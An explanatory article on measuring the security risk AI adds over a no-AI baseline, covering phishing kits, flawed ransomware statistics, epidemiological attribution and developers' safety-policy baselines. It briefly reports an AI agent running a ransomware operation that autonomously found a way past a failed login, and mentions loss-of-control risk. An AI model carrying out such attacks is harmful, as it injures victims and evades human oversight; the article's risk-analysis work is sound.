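# Counterfactual risk accounting for AI: measuring the security risk that AI adds

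## What does it mean to charge AI only for the risk it adds?

Counterfactual risk accounting is a method for estimating how much AI adds to dangers that would exist in some form without it. The analyst compares a world with AI to a world without it and attributes only the difference to AI. Researchers and AI developers apply the method mainly to deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons, where criminals and hostile states were active long before chatbots and already had working tools.

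Darcula, for example, is a business that rents out software for phishing, which means tricking people into typing their card details into a fake website. In December 2023, people in many countries began to get text messages about parcels waiting at the post office. Researchers at the security firm mnemonic clicked the link in one message and traced the fake page to a program called Magic Cat. The program included ready-made imitations of a few hundred brands and showed the operator what each victim typed, character by character. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK, which investigated alongside mnemonic, counted 13 million clicks and 884,000 people who entered card details in seven months from late 2023 to mid-2024, according to heise online's *Phishing network around "Darcula" exposed for scam text messages*.

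Darcula added generative AI later. On 23 April 2025, its customers gained a tool that writes phishing forms in any language and translates them on request, according to Netcraft's *AI-Enabled Darcula-Suite Makes Phishing Kits More Accessible, Easier to Deploy*. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *2 PhaaS 2 Furious* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Darcula had replaced its fixed templates with AI-powered page generators.

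AI is clearly not responsible for all of Darcula's harm. In December 2025 Google sued the group over the theft of nearly 900,000 card numbers, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Google Sues Chinese ‘Darcula’ Group Over Alleged Phishing Scheme* (2025), but NRK had counted about as many before Darcula added its AI feature in April 2025. Measuring the rise in thefts after that date wouldn't isolate AI's effect either, because only about two months earlier Darcula had been preparing to launch a redesigned kit. Netcraft's *The Bleeding Edge of Phishing* explains that this kit automated an ordinary web browser, so that criminals with no technical skill could clone any brand's site. A rise in the spring of 2025 would mix the effects of both changes. The useful comparison is with a Darcula that had the new kit but no AI, which can't be observed.

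### Risk, baseline and the difference between them

In this method, risk combines how likely various attacks are with how much damage they would do. The method measures risk as expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the damage from a success.

To fill in those numbers, an analyst needs a threat model, which is a description of who attacks, what they attack, how they do it, and what harm follows. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes the central task as mapping the pathways from an AI model to a severe outcome. For Darcula, the attacker might be a fraudster who cannot program, and the target might be anyone with a phone and a bank card. The fraudster might send a text message that leads to a fake page, steal the victim's card details there, and load the card into their own digital wallet.

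The baseline is the comparison world, or the level of risk in it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, takes as its baseline attackers who make little or no use of AI. Total risk is the whole level of risk in a world, whatever its causes. Added risk is then a subtraction:

added risk = risk in the world with AI − risk in the baseline

Suppose, with invented figures, that a crew runs 1,000 phishing campaigns a year without AI and 1,500 with it, and that each has a 2% chance of doing $50,000 of damage:

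(1,500 × 0.02 × $50,000) − (1,000 × 0.02 × $50,000) = $1.5 million − $1 million = $500,000 a year

The total risk with AI is $1.5 million, and AI adds a third of it. Much of the literature uses "marginal", "incremental" or "counterfactual" risk for the added risk in the formula, and "absolute risk" for the total.

Uplift, a narrower idea, is how much better a person or group does at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of uplift: a higher chance of success per attack, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to go after richer and better defended victims. For the invented crew, AI increased only the number of attacks.

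Large uplift can add almost no risk if few people attempt the task or existing defences stop the result, but a slight improvement can cause large losses when it helps thousands of fraudsters. Developers often base their own safety rules on uplift, sometimes without giving a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for setting its danger threshold at "material uplift" without specifying how much uplift is material.

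The added risk can also be zero, if the AI does for the attacker only what an older tool did equally well. It can be negative if AI helps defenders more than attackers, since the world with AI includes the defenders' AI too. If the banks in the example used AI filters that cut each campaign's chance of success to 1%, the crew's 1,500 campaigns would do $750,000 of expected damage. The added risk would be minus $250,000, even though the crew used AI in every campaign. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly defines the marginal risk of openly releasing a model as the extent to which the release "would increase or decrease a given risk" relative to existing alternatives.

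Added risk is therefore a claim about what AI caused. Studying the attacks that happened can't settle it, because an analyst also has to estimate what would have happened without AI. One way is to model the attempts, success rates and damage of attackers who lack AI. Another is to run a small experiment that gives some volunteers an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then compares how they do. A third is to infer it from the years before the AI arrived, though Darcula's redesigned kit complicates that comparison.

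Each route also depends on a choice of baseline, which may be the world as it was in 2023 or one that already contains every model on the market. Even the world that analysts can observe is poorly recorded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that, for most risks, there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe AI-related harms are.

### Six steps from the dispute over open models

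The method entered AI debates through an argument about open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download, alter and run the model. The developer cannot take the weights back and usually cannot see what people do with them. By 2023, some researchers were warning that open models would help people produce disinformation, scams and biological weapons, while others stressed the benefits for science and competition. Governments had begun to ask for advice.

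Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the two camps were partly talking past each other. An open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the public internet. Researchers who look only at the model will find a danger, and researchers who compare it with a web search may find very little. The authors therefore asked how much risk open models add beyond closed models and older technology, and they set out six steps for answering:

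1. Identify the threat. Name the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is, since a lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and resources.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Phishing, disinformation and attacks on infrastructure all happen anyway.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
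4. Give evidence of added risk. Open models may only duplicate what is already available, or create a problem that current defences already handle: a filter that catches phishing emails can catch them whether a person or a machine wrote them. They may also create something new, or produce so much of something old that the defences give way.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the new risk. Defenders adapt, sometimes with the help of the same models.
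6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve or how quickly attackers will take them up.

Steps 2 and 3 describe the baseline and take most of the work. The baseline can be something other than the present situation. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights or sell access through a controlled interface should compare open release with controlled access. Kapoor and colleagues add that the analyst must then judge the controlled version's safeguards by how well they actually work, including those that users can get around.

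Kapoor and colleagues then chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and scored it against the six steps. Six of the seven were incomplete. Hazell's 2023 study of personalised phishing emails described the threat clearly but did not examine whether the emails would get past the protections already built into email services. Musser's study of disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of spreading it, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably the larger expense. Gopal and colleagues, writing about pandemic pathogens, made no comparison with information freely available online. Four of the seven studies scored nothing on the step that asks for evidence of added risk.

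The exception was a study by Thiel and colleagues of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. It measured the baseline and found that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums it examined.

The finding that six of the seven studies were incomplete shows that in early 2024, people on both sides of the debate over open models were mostly arguing without a measured baseline. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but that it does not by itself show that open models increase the risk. It does not show that they leave the risk unchanged, either. One study per kind of misuse is also a small sample, and Kapoor and colleagues did not require the studies they picked to have attempted the comparison.

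The idea caught on quickly, and by January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* recorded a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged in this way. The Frontier Model Forum lists heightened marginal risk among the features that make a danger suitable for developers' special safety frameworks, so a danger would not qualify if the model only matched what a search engine already provides. In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues used the comparison to set the scope of their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They cover misuse and accidents but not loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes this risk worse than a closed release would. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

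### Two judgements from 2024

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two kinds of misuse themselves and came to opposite results.

One was automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find security flaws in other software. The baseline was already high because attackers had long used free toolkits for testing a system's defences, as well as fuzzers, programs that feed unexpected input to software until something breaks. Defenders could run the same tools first, and companies paid outsiders to report flaws. The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models.

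Keeping the weights closed would not obviously have helped, because hunting for flaws is often legitimate work and a developer would struggle to tell which users were criminals. The authors showed ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open one, a piece of code with a recently disclosed flaw, and both spotted it. Language models had also begun to improve defenders' fuzzers. The authors judged the added risk of open models to be low for finding flaws, and noted that writing malicious software would need a separate analysis.

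The other was altered intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of real people made without their consent. Here too, the baseline was above zero. People had used Photoshop to make such pictures for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram, built on cruder techniques, had produced more than 100,000 of them by 2020. Open image models added to this risk because a user could adapt one to produce sexual images of a particular person and then share the adapted version, which people with no skill could use.

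Developers of closed models could enforce restrictions, whereas users of open models easily removed them. Several cases with identifiable victims had already occurred. Many of the models ran on a phone or a laptop, so nobody could realistically withdraw them. The remaining options were to act against the specially adapted versions and the distribution of the images. The authors judged the added risk considerable and good defences hard to find.

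The ratings differ because in 2024 attackers looking for software flaws had good substitutes for an open model, and the defenders they faced gained from the same technology. People making fake images had only poorer substitutes, and their victims gained nothing from the technology. Neither rating follows from how serious the harm is, since a flaw in widely used software can do enormous damage.

Both ratings date from February 2024. The low one assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Discoveries of software flaws surged in 2026, and in May of that year Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported its first case of criminals with an attack on a previously unknown flaw that it believes they developed with AI. The flaw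 was a mistake in the program's logic, of a sort that fuzzers are not designed to catch, so the older tools were a weaker substitute for AI here than the 2024 analysis supposed. Google thinks it may have stopped the attack before anyone used it. It did not say which model the criminals had, so the case is much weaker evidence about the risk added by publishing a model's weights than about the risk added by AI in general.

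## Why not count every attack in which AI was used?

An involvement count is a tally of every incident in which someone used AI, such as the attack that Google reported in May 2026. It can be far from AI's actual contribution to crime, because it includes any incidents that would have happened without AI. It is much easier to produce than an estimate of added risk, though, because it doesn't require a comparison world.

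Suppose a country would suffer 1,000 attacks a year without AI. With AI it suffers 1,300, and the attackers use AI in 700 of them. The involvement count is 700, but the added risk, measured in attacks, is 1,300 − 1,000 = 300. If AI prevents no attacks and causes only attacks in which it is used, the other 400 attacks involving AI would have happened without it. Taking AI away from the country's criminals would therefore prevent 300 attacks, fewer than half of the 700.

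### When the count is too high and when it is too low

The number of attacks involving AI exceeds the number AI adds by the most when AI only replaces an older method, because it then adds no risk. If everyone who now asks a chatbot to write a phishing page would otherwise have rented a phishing kit, the involvement count would still be 700.

For the 2026 edition of its yearly survey of data breaches, the American telecoms company Verizon worked with the AI developer Anthropic to classify what attackers did with AI. According to TechTarget, less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. This is consistent with AI replacing methods that attackers already had, but doesn't prove it, because AI can also let people use common techniques they couldn't have managed before. Black Kite's *Ransomware Groups Are Vibe-Coding Their Way Past Old Defenses* (2026) argues that AI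 has made a narrow set of tasks much cheaper for ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's files and demand payment. That may well lead to more attacks, even if every step is familiar.

AI can also bring forward an attack that would have happened later anyway. Suppose 100 of the 300 extra attacks would otherwise have happened the following year. If AI changes nothing else in the second year, the added risk is 300 attacks over one year but 200 over two. The involvement count includes all 100 over either period, so it overstates AI's effect more over two years than over one.

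An earlier attack can still be worse than a later one. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) says that attackers can now compromise systems within hours, where they previously needed months. A company might have repaired the flaw in those months. The slower attack would then have failed, so the break-in happened only because of AI.

If AI makes attacks more damaging, counting attacks is no longer enough. Let an ordinary attack do $50,000 of damage and an AI-assisted one $80,000:

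without AI: 1,000 × $50,000 = $50 million

with AI: (600 × $50,000) + (700 × $80,000) = $86 million

The added risk is $36 million. Of this, $24 million comes from the 300 new attacks, and $12 million comes from the extra $30,000 of damage in each of the 400 attacks that would have happened anyway. An analyst would overstate the added risk at $56 million by counting all the damage from AI-assisted attacks, or understate it at $24 million by counting only the new attacks.

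The involvement count is too low when AI leaves no trace. A criminal may learn a technique from a chatbot and then carry it out by hand, or may use no AI but exploit a flaw that an AI coding tool left in a company's software. If investigators in the example recognised AI in only 200 of the 700 attacks, they would report 100 fewer than the 300 that AI added.

An official American count shows how hard it can be to tell whether such a count is too high or too low. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center published a separate figure for AI for the first time in its report on 2025. It linked AI to 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints (about 2%) and to more than $893 million of the $20.877 billion in losses (about 4%), according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*.

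According to Shadow AI Watch, the FBI identifies these cases from victims' statements and the keywords in them, and accepts that the true number could be higher. A victim who never realised that a machine wrote the messages would not mention AI. But $632 million of the losses came from investment scams, an old kind of fraud that would have taken some of that money without AI. The figure therefore probably undercounts the use of AI, and it could either overstate or understate the risk that AI adds.

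### Excess cases and etiologic cases

Epidemiologists met the same problem when they tried to say how much disease a hazard such as radiation causes. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, found that textbooks were using one name, the attributable fraction, for at least three different quantities. The excess fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred during the study period without the exposure. The etiologic fraction is the share of cases in which the exposure played a causal part, including those of people who would have fallen ill anyway but fell ill sooner because of it:

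excess fraction = cases that would not have occurred ÷ all cases

etiologic fraction = (cases that would not have occurred + cases that only came sooner) ÷ all cases

One of their examples is a soldier at the Somme who is killed by a machine gun ten seconds before an artillery shell explodes in his trench. The machine gun caused his death, so he is an etiologic case. But if the shell would have killed him anyway, the day's death toll would have been the same without the machine gun, so he is not an excess case.

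Greenland and Robins imagine a group of veterans exposed to radiation in a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, but only 18 would have without the exposure. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%. The etiologic fraction depends on what the radiation did inside their bodies.

The radiation may have caused mutations in six men and had no effect on the rest, in which case the etiologic fraction is also 25%. Or it may have made leukemia appear five years early in everyone who was going to get it. Six of the 24 cases appeared in the last five years of the study, and without radiation they would have appeared after it ended. The other 18 would still have appeared during the study, but later. In that case, radiation harmed all 24 men, and the etiologic fraction is 100%.

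The rates are the same in both stories. They show how many cases occurred and, given a good comparison group, how many would have occurred anyway. The exposure must have caused the six extra cases, so the etiologic fraction is at least 25%. Radiation could also have hastened any number of the other 18, from none to all, so the fraction could be as high as 100%. Greenland and Robins point out that studying more veterans would not narrow this range. Narrowing it would require knowing how radiation causes leukemia.

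Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, show that as other routes to an illness become more common, more of the exposed people would have fallen ill anyway. In one of their examples, an exposed person needs one further factor to fall ill through the exposure, and two different factors to fall ill without it. If 40% of people have each factor, independently of the others, 6.4% of the exposed have all three and would fall ill either way. If 60% instead have one of the two factors needed without the exposure, the figure rises to 9.6%.

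The more ready-made attack kits criminals can buy, the more AI-assisted attacks would probably have happened without AI. The risk an AI model adds can therefore be low because kits are easy to buy or because the model is weak. If the police shut down the kit sellers, the same model could add more risk.

With attacks there is a further complication, because a criminal can use AI without its making any difference. Suppose that, of the 700 AI-assisted attacks, 300 would not have happened without AI and AI brought another 250 forward within the year. In the last 150 it did nothing more than correct the spelling in a ransom note. There are then three counts, each of which answers a different question:

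| Count | Attacks | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement count | 700 | In how many attacks did someone use AI? |
| Attacks that AI caused or hastened | 550 | In how many attacks did AI play a causal part? |
| Added attacks | 300 | How many fewer attacks would there be without AI? |

The yearly totals of 1,000 and 1,300 give only the 300. A perfect record of who used AI would also give the 700. To find the 550, we would have to examine what the AI did in individual attacks. Even that count would leave out attacks that AI made more damaging without changing the day they happened, because Greenland and Robins define an etiologic case by its timing. They suggest handling severity by treating each level of harm as an event with its own date.

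### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

The best-known figure of this kind was unsound even as a count of attacks that involved AI. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI was driving 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of the authors worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, which sells an AI-driven tool for assessing cyber risk. Their working paper linked 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors".

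Siegel and colleagues labelled eight ransomware groups as AI-enabled and counted all 2,272 attacks that the paper lists for them. They did not establish whether anyone had used AI in a particular attack.

The total of 2,811 is just as odd, because it exactly matches the number of attacks in 2024 by the ten groups in the paper's table of leading "AI-associated" gangs. The 539 attacks outside the 80.83% were by Play and Medusa, two groups in that table. The 80.83% is therefore the other eight gangs' share of attacks by these ten, and it leaves out ransomware attacks by any other group.

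The evidence for the labels was also thin. The paper cites advisories from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, for four of the eight groups, which account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks. According to *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025), none of the CISA advisories the paper cites mentions AI. For Akira, a group with 314 attacks, the source is a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is no evidence about 2024. FunkSec, with 74 attacks, is the only group for which the title of the cited source describes AI-powered ransomware as already in use.

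Specialists objected to the paper in October 2025. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of these gangs, called it "absolutely ridiculous". He noted that REvil, which the paper presents as using AI to set its ransom demands, was operating before the boom in generative AI. Gooding noted that the paper came with neither a dataset nor a definition of "AI-enabled". Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, said he had laughed at the title and then harder at the method, TechRadar reported in *Well, that is awkward*.

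By 31 October MIT had taken the paper offline and replaced it with a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that ransomware gangs were using AI more, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare. MIT Sloan also edited its own article about the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, which now carries an editor's note about the removed references. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration.

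The claim had meanwhile become stronger as it was repeated. Safe Security's *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* stated that AI was now automating over 80% of ransomware operations, but the original figure counted attacks by certain gangs and didn't measure how much of the work AI did.

Even if Siegel and colleagues had been right that these gangs used AI in every attack, the added risk would still be unknown. Their table shows the ten groups carrying out 2,751 attacks in 2023 and 2,811 in 2024, a rise of only 60. That rise isn't the added risk either, because AI already existed in 2023 and gangs grow and shrink for many other reasons. But such a small rise makes it hard to read the 2,272 as attacks that AI caused.

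Beaumont also wrote in October 2025 that he had never seen an AI ransomware incident, but one has since occurred. SoftwareSeni's *AI-powered cybersecurity and the offence-defence arms race* describes JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation run by an AI agent. When a login failed, the agent diagnosed the problem and had a working alternative in 31 seconds, without human help.

Careful counts of attacks involving AI will probably rise, and careless counts may rise too. In May 2026, a ThaiCERT headline attributed 31% of recent data breaches to AI-assisted attacks. In Verizon's survey, 31% is the share of breaches that began with the exploitation of any software flaw, with or without AI, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*.

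### What the involvement count is good for

Greenland and Robins decline to name a best measure. For planning and policy they generally favour the excess fraction, because a planner needs to know how many cases an exposure adds. But they also give the example of deaths caused by homelessness. People saved from freezing by dormitories might soon die of something else, so the gain in years of life could be small. They think a society should still be troubled if homelessness plays a large part in causing deaths.

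The involvement count is the easiest of the three to produce, since a developer or a police force can compile one from records it already holds. It can also show where safeguards might act. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches their activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and finds that attackers used AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

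A developer deciding where to put its alarms needs to know how attackers use AI, whether or not the attacks would have happened anyway. But a count of attacks in which AI was used doesn't measure how much harm the alarms would prevent, because a blocked attacker may go back to an older tool. The proportions in Anthropic's count are also unreliable for attackers in general, because the company included only the banned accounts for which it had enough detail.

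Involvement also matters for complicity. If a fraudster uses an AI model for a theft he would have committed anyway, the model doesn't add to the number of thefts, but it helped him commit this one, and people may reasonably ask what its developer knew. Similarly, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts often count an exposure as a contributory cause if the event would have happened later or not at all without it. In the example, that standard covers the 550 attacks that AI caused or hastened.

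Totals alone will rarely settle such a case. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, explains the usual rule of thumb. If exposed people fall ill at more than twice the normal rate, the exposure probably caused a typical victim's illness. Below twice the rate, the exposure may still be the probable cause, because the figures give only a lower bound on the probability that it caused the illness.

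In the example, attacks rose to 1.3 times their former number, which implies a probability of at least 23% that AI played a part in a given attack. That bound isn't enough for a victim to show that AI probably played a part, or for a developer to show that it probably didn't. Both would need a record of what the attacker asked the model to do, which is also needed for a good count of attacks involving AI.

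## Which world without AI is the right comparison?

The invented country that suffered 1,300 attacks in a year would have suffered 1,000 "without AI", but that phrase could describe several worlds. The country's criminals might have no chatbots or coding assistants at all, or only the weaker ones of a few years ago. They might lack one company's newest model but have other companies' models. The number of attacks would differ in each world, and so would the added risk.

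### Seven baselines for one model

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and a moderately skilled crew using it would have a 32% chance of breaking into a typical small company within a month. This table gives invented figures for the same crew with something else in the model's place:

| What the crew has instead | Chance of success | What the new model adds | Question that the comparison answers |
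|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 10% | 22 points | How much has generative AI as a whole changed the danger? |
| Internet search and existing tools | 12% | 20 points | How much does the model help someone who uses no chatbot today? |
| The best models of 2023 | 13% | 19 points | How much has progress since 2023 added? |
| The best open model available now | 25% | 7 points | What does the model offer beyond what anyone can already download? |
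| The developer's previous model | 27% | 5 points | What does the upgrade change? |
| A competitor's model | 30% | 2 points | What would the crew lose if only this developer held back? |
| A human expert without AI | 40% | −8 points | Can the model replace a specialist? |

These percentages measure uplift and not added risk, but changing the baseline alone has moved the result from 22 points to below zero.

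Comparing against a world with no generative AI gives the highest estimate of added risk, because it attributes to the new model everything that earlier models had already made possible. This comparison suits a government that wants to know how generative AI has affected crime. It overstates the risk added by a single release, since blocking that release would not remove the earlier models.

Internet search is easier to use as a baseline in an experiment, because the volunteers without the model need only a browser. But ordinary search engines now show AI-written answers above the links. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, note that Amazon's policy compares its models with "existing tools", which might include other models. A chatbot is arguably such a tool. If the volunteers may use a competitor's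 model, the 20 points in the table shrink to 2.

Using the best models of 2023 as the baseline gives nearly the same figure as using no AI, because in this example those models helped the crew only a little. The gap between this baseline and newer AI widens as AI improves, so the baseline is useful for tracking how much the danger has grown. But an experimenter would need working copies of the old models, and developers have retired some of them.

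Using a newer model as the baseline lowers the estimate of added risk. A developer can easily test its previous model, but if it releases upgrades often, each will differ little from the last. The best open model is a better guide to what an attacker could certainly get.

Using a competitor's model as the baseline gives the lowest estimate of any AI baseline in the table. That estimate is probably also the least reliable, because the developer has to judge a system it didn't build. Williams and colleagues warn that a competitor's public statements may exaggerate its model's performance. If they do, the developer's own model will seem to add less risk than it does.

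Most crews could never have hired a human expert, so the model's score of 8 points below the expert's doesn't measure the risk it adds for them. The comparison with an expert is more useful as a warning sign. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which a model crosses if it can stand in for scarce human expertise. This means that a well-funded team could do with the model what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Matching the expert is therefore alarming, even though matching a competitor's model is usually taken as reassuring.

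Outside security, the natural comparison is often with whatever the AI replaces. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, consider organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system but can't check either one against the right answers, because these are unknown or too expensive to obtain. They note that people often consider a long-standing process safe only by convention. If the old process is dangerous, the AI system that replaces it can be dangerous without adding any risk.

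### Snapshots and projections

An analyst who has decided which AI to remove must also decide what happens to everything else. The status quo is the world as it is today, with its attackers, defences and technology. A projected counterfactual is an estimate of how the world would have developed without the AI. Many comparisons use a snapshot of an earlier year as if it were a projection.

Suppose a country had 1,000 attacks in 2023, when AI made no difference to crime, and 1,600 in 2026. AI added 600 attacks in 2026 only if all other changes since 2023 would have cancelled out, leaving 1,000 attacks without AI. If attacks would have grown by 10% a year anyway, because phishing kits were getting cheaper, there would have been 1,331 without AI, so AI added only 269. If better defences would instead have cut attacks by 5% a year, there would have been 857, so AI added 743.

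The Frontier Model Forum raises a related objection to fixed baselines, that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. This is a good objection to freezing the whole world at some date, but a fixed baseline needs to freeze only the AI. Anthropic's policy describes a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, in which other technology could have kept improving. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* instead uses the "tools available in 2021" for one of its biological and chemical thresholds, which seems to freeze other tools too.

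The choice of baseline can change which effects are attributed to AI. Darcula's redesigned phishing kit of 2025, for example, needed no AI, so it would still exist in a world that lacked only the newer AI models. It would not exist in a world limited to the tools of 2021, so comparing against that world would wrongly attribute the kit's effect to AI.

The comparison should remove AI from defenders as well as attackers. A 2026 without generative AI would lack the spam filters that use it, and defenders couldn't use it to find security flaws before criminals do. An analyst who removes AI only from the attackers makes the baseline too safe and so overestimates the risk that AI adds.

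The opposite mistake is to leave some of AI's harm in the baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) bases its "no-AI" level of cybercrime on an estimate of worldwide losses from early 2026. If the surveys behind that estimate cover years in which criminals were already using AI, the baseline includes losses that AI caused, and the calculated added risk is too low.

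One threshold in Anthropic's policy does rest on a projection, though of the pace of AI research rather than of attacks. Anthropic would treat AI progress as dramatically accelerated if it ran at twice the rate the company would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The doubling must also plausibly be due largely to automated research. This baseline includes ordinary progress, so only the extra speed counts. An analyst could similarly estimate the trend in attacks before AI and extend it, but the extension becomes less trustworthy with every year since the trend was last visible.

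A decision about a single release also requires a projection. The status quo is today's world without the new model, but a competitor may publish an equally capable one in three months, in which case the release might add risk only until then. A developer that wants to release has a reason to believe such a forecast, and its own release may also lead the competitor to publish sooner.

### How ten acceptable releases can add up

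Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide the possible baselines into two groups. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The pre-AI baseline stays fixed, while the post-AI baseline rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous model.

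They warn that with a moving baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose that some kind of catastrophic attack has a 1% chance of happening each year. A developer will release a model only if it adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to that chance, compared with the model before it. Ten releases follow, and each adds 0.15 points:

1% + (10 × 0.15 points) = 2.5%

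Every release passes the test, but the yearly risk has risen from 1% to 2.5%. If it stayed at 2.5%, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 22%, compared with just under 10% at 1%. If the developer had compared every release with the original 1%, using the same limit of 0.2 percentage points, the second release would have failed, because the first two together add 0.3 points.

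The moving test limits what each release adds but not the number of releases. A developer with an upgrade that adds 0.3 points could split it into two releases and pass both times. Small steps are also hard to measure. A developer whose tests can't distinguish 0.15 points from 0.25 could exceed its own limit without noticing.

The ten releases could come from several companies. Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which several companies each make a small, apparently justified increase in risk and nobody notices the total. The Frontier Model Forum calls the same process "risk creep". It adds that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

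The additions accumulate only if each model lets attackers do something they couldn't do with the previous ones. Even then, the risk would return to 1% each time if defenders improved enough between releases to remove 0.15 points. But a developer that measures only the risk added by the latest model can't distinguish that outcome from a rise to 2.5%.

Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. For the tenth release in the example, a developer could report both the 0.15-point increase over the ninth model and the 1.5-point increase over the original baseline, so that readers can see the drift.

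### The case for a moving baseline

A fixed baseline can also mislead. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model that raises the yearly risk from 1% to 2.5%, and another then finishes a model with the same abilities. Measured against the 1% baseline, the second model appears to add 1.5 percentage points and fails the test. But attackers can already use the first model, so holding back the second might leave the risk at 2.5%.

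This argument is strongest when the first model is open, because a baseline without that model then describes a world nobody can restore. The argument is weaker when the model is closed, because the company that runs it can still ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model.

The Frontier Model Forum also argues that a developer that kept to 2023 standards while others went ahead with weaker safeguards would be at a disadvantage, and might not be able to keep doing so without industry-wide standards. This explains why companies favor a moving baseline, but it doesn't show that the resulting risk estimates are right.

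For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for a second, equally capable model with equally weak safeguards to leave the total risk unchanged:

- Attackers know that the first model exists and can help them.
- They can switch to it with little trouble.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. A criminal may have heard of only the most famous chatbot, or lack the hardware to run a large open model. Two models may also have different strengths, so that an attacker can do more with both than with either alone. In any of these cases, the second model adds risk even though the first was already available. The right figure in the example would then be above zero, and it could exceed 1.5 points if the models were much more dangerous together.

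Other fields also use moving baselines, with different safeguards. Williams and colleagues mention research on dangerous viruses, where people sometimes argue that one more laboratory adds little risk if several already work with the same virus. That research is under strict regulation, which AI development mostly lacks. They also mention GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

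GAMAB's baseline moves, but it can't drift upwards as the baseline did over the ten releases, because GAMAB permits no increase in risk. The standard becomes stricter as transport becomes safer. An AI developer that copied the rule but used the most dangerous available model as its baseline would get a much weaker standard, since the risk it was allowed to add would rise whenever a competitor released a more dangerous model.

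### The baselines in developers' policies

Large AI developers publish safety policies with thresholds at which a model needs extra safeguards. The policies refer to these comparison worlds:

| Developer | Date of policy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | The best AI models of 2023, for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | A world "without generative AI", for all misuse thresholds |
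| OpenAI | May 2026 | The tools of 2021, for helping novices create known biological or chemical threats |
| Meta | April 2026 | Existing tools without general-purpose AI, for choosing which outcomes to cover |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Tools and information available now, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

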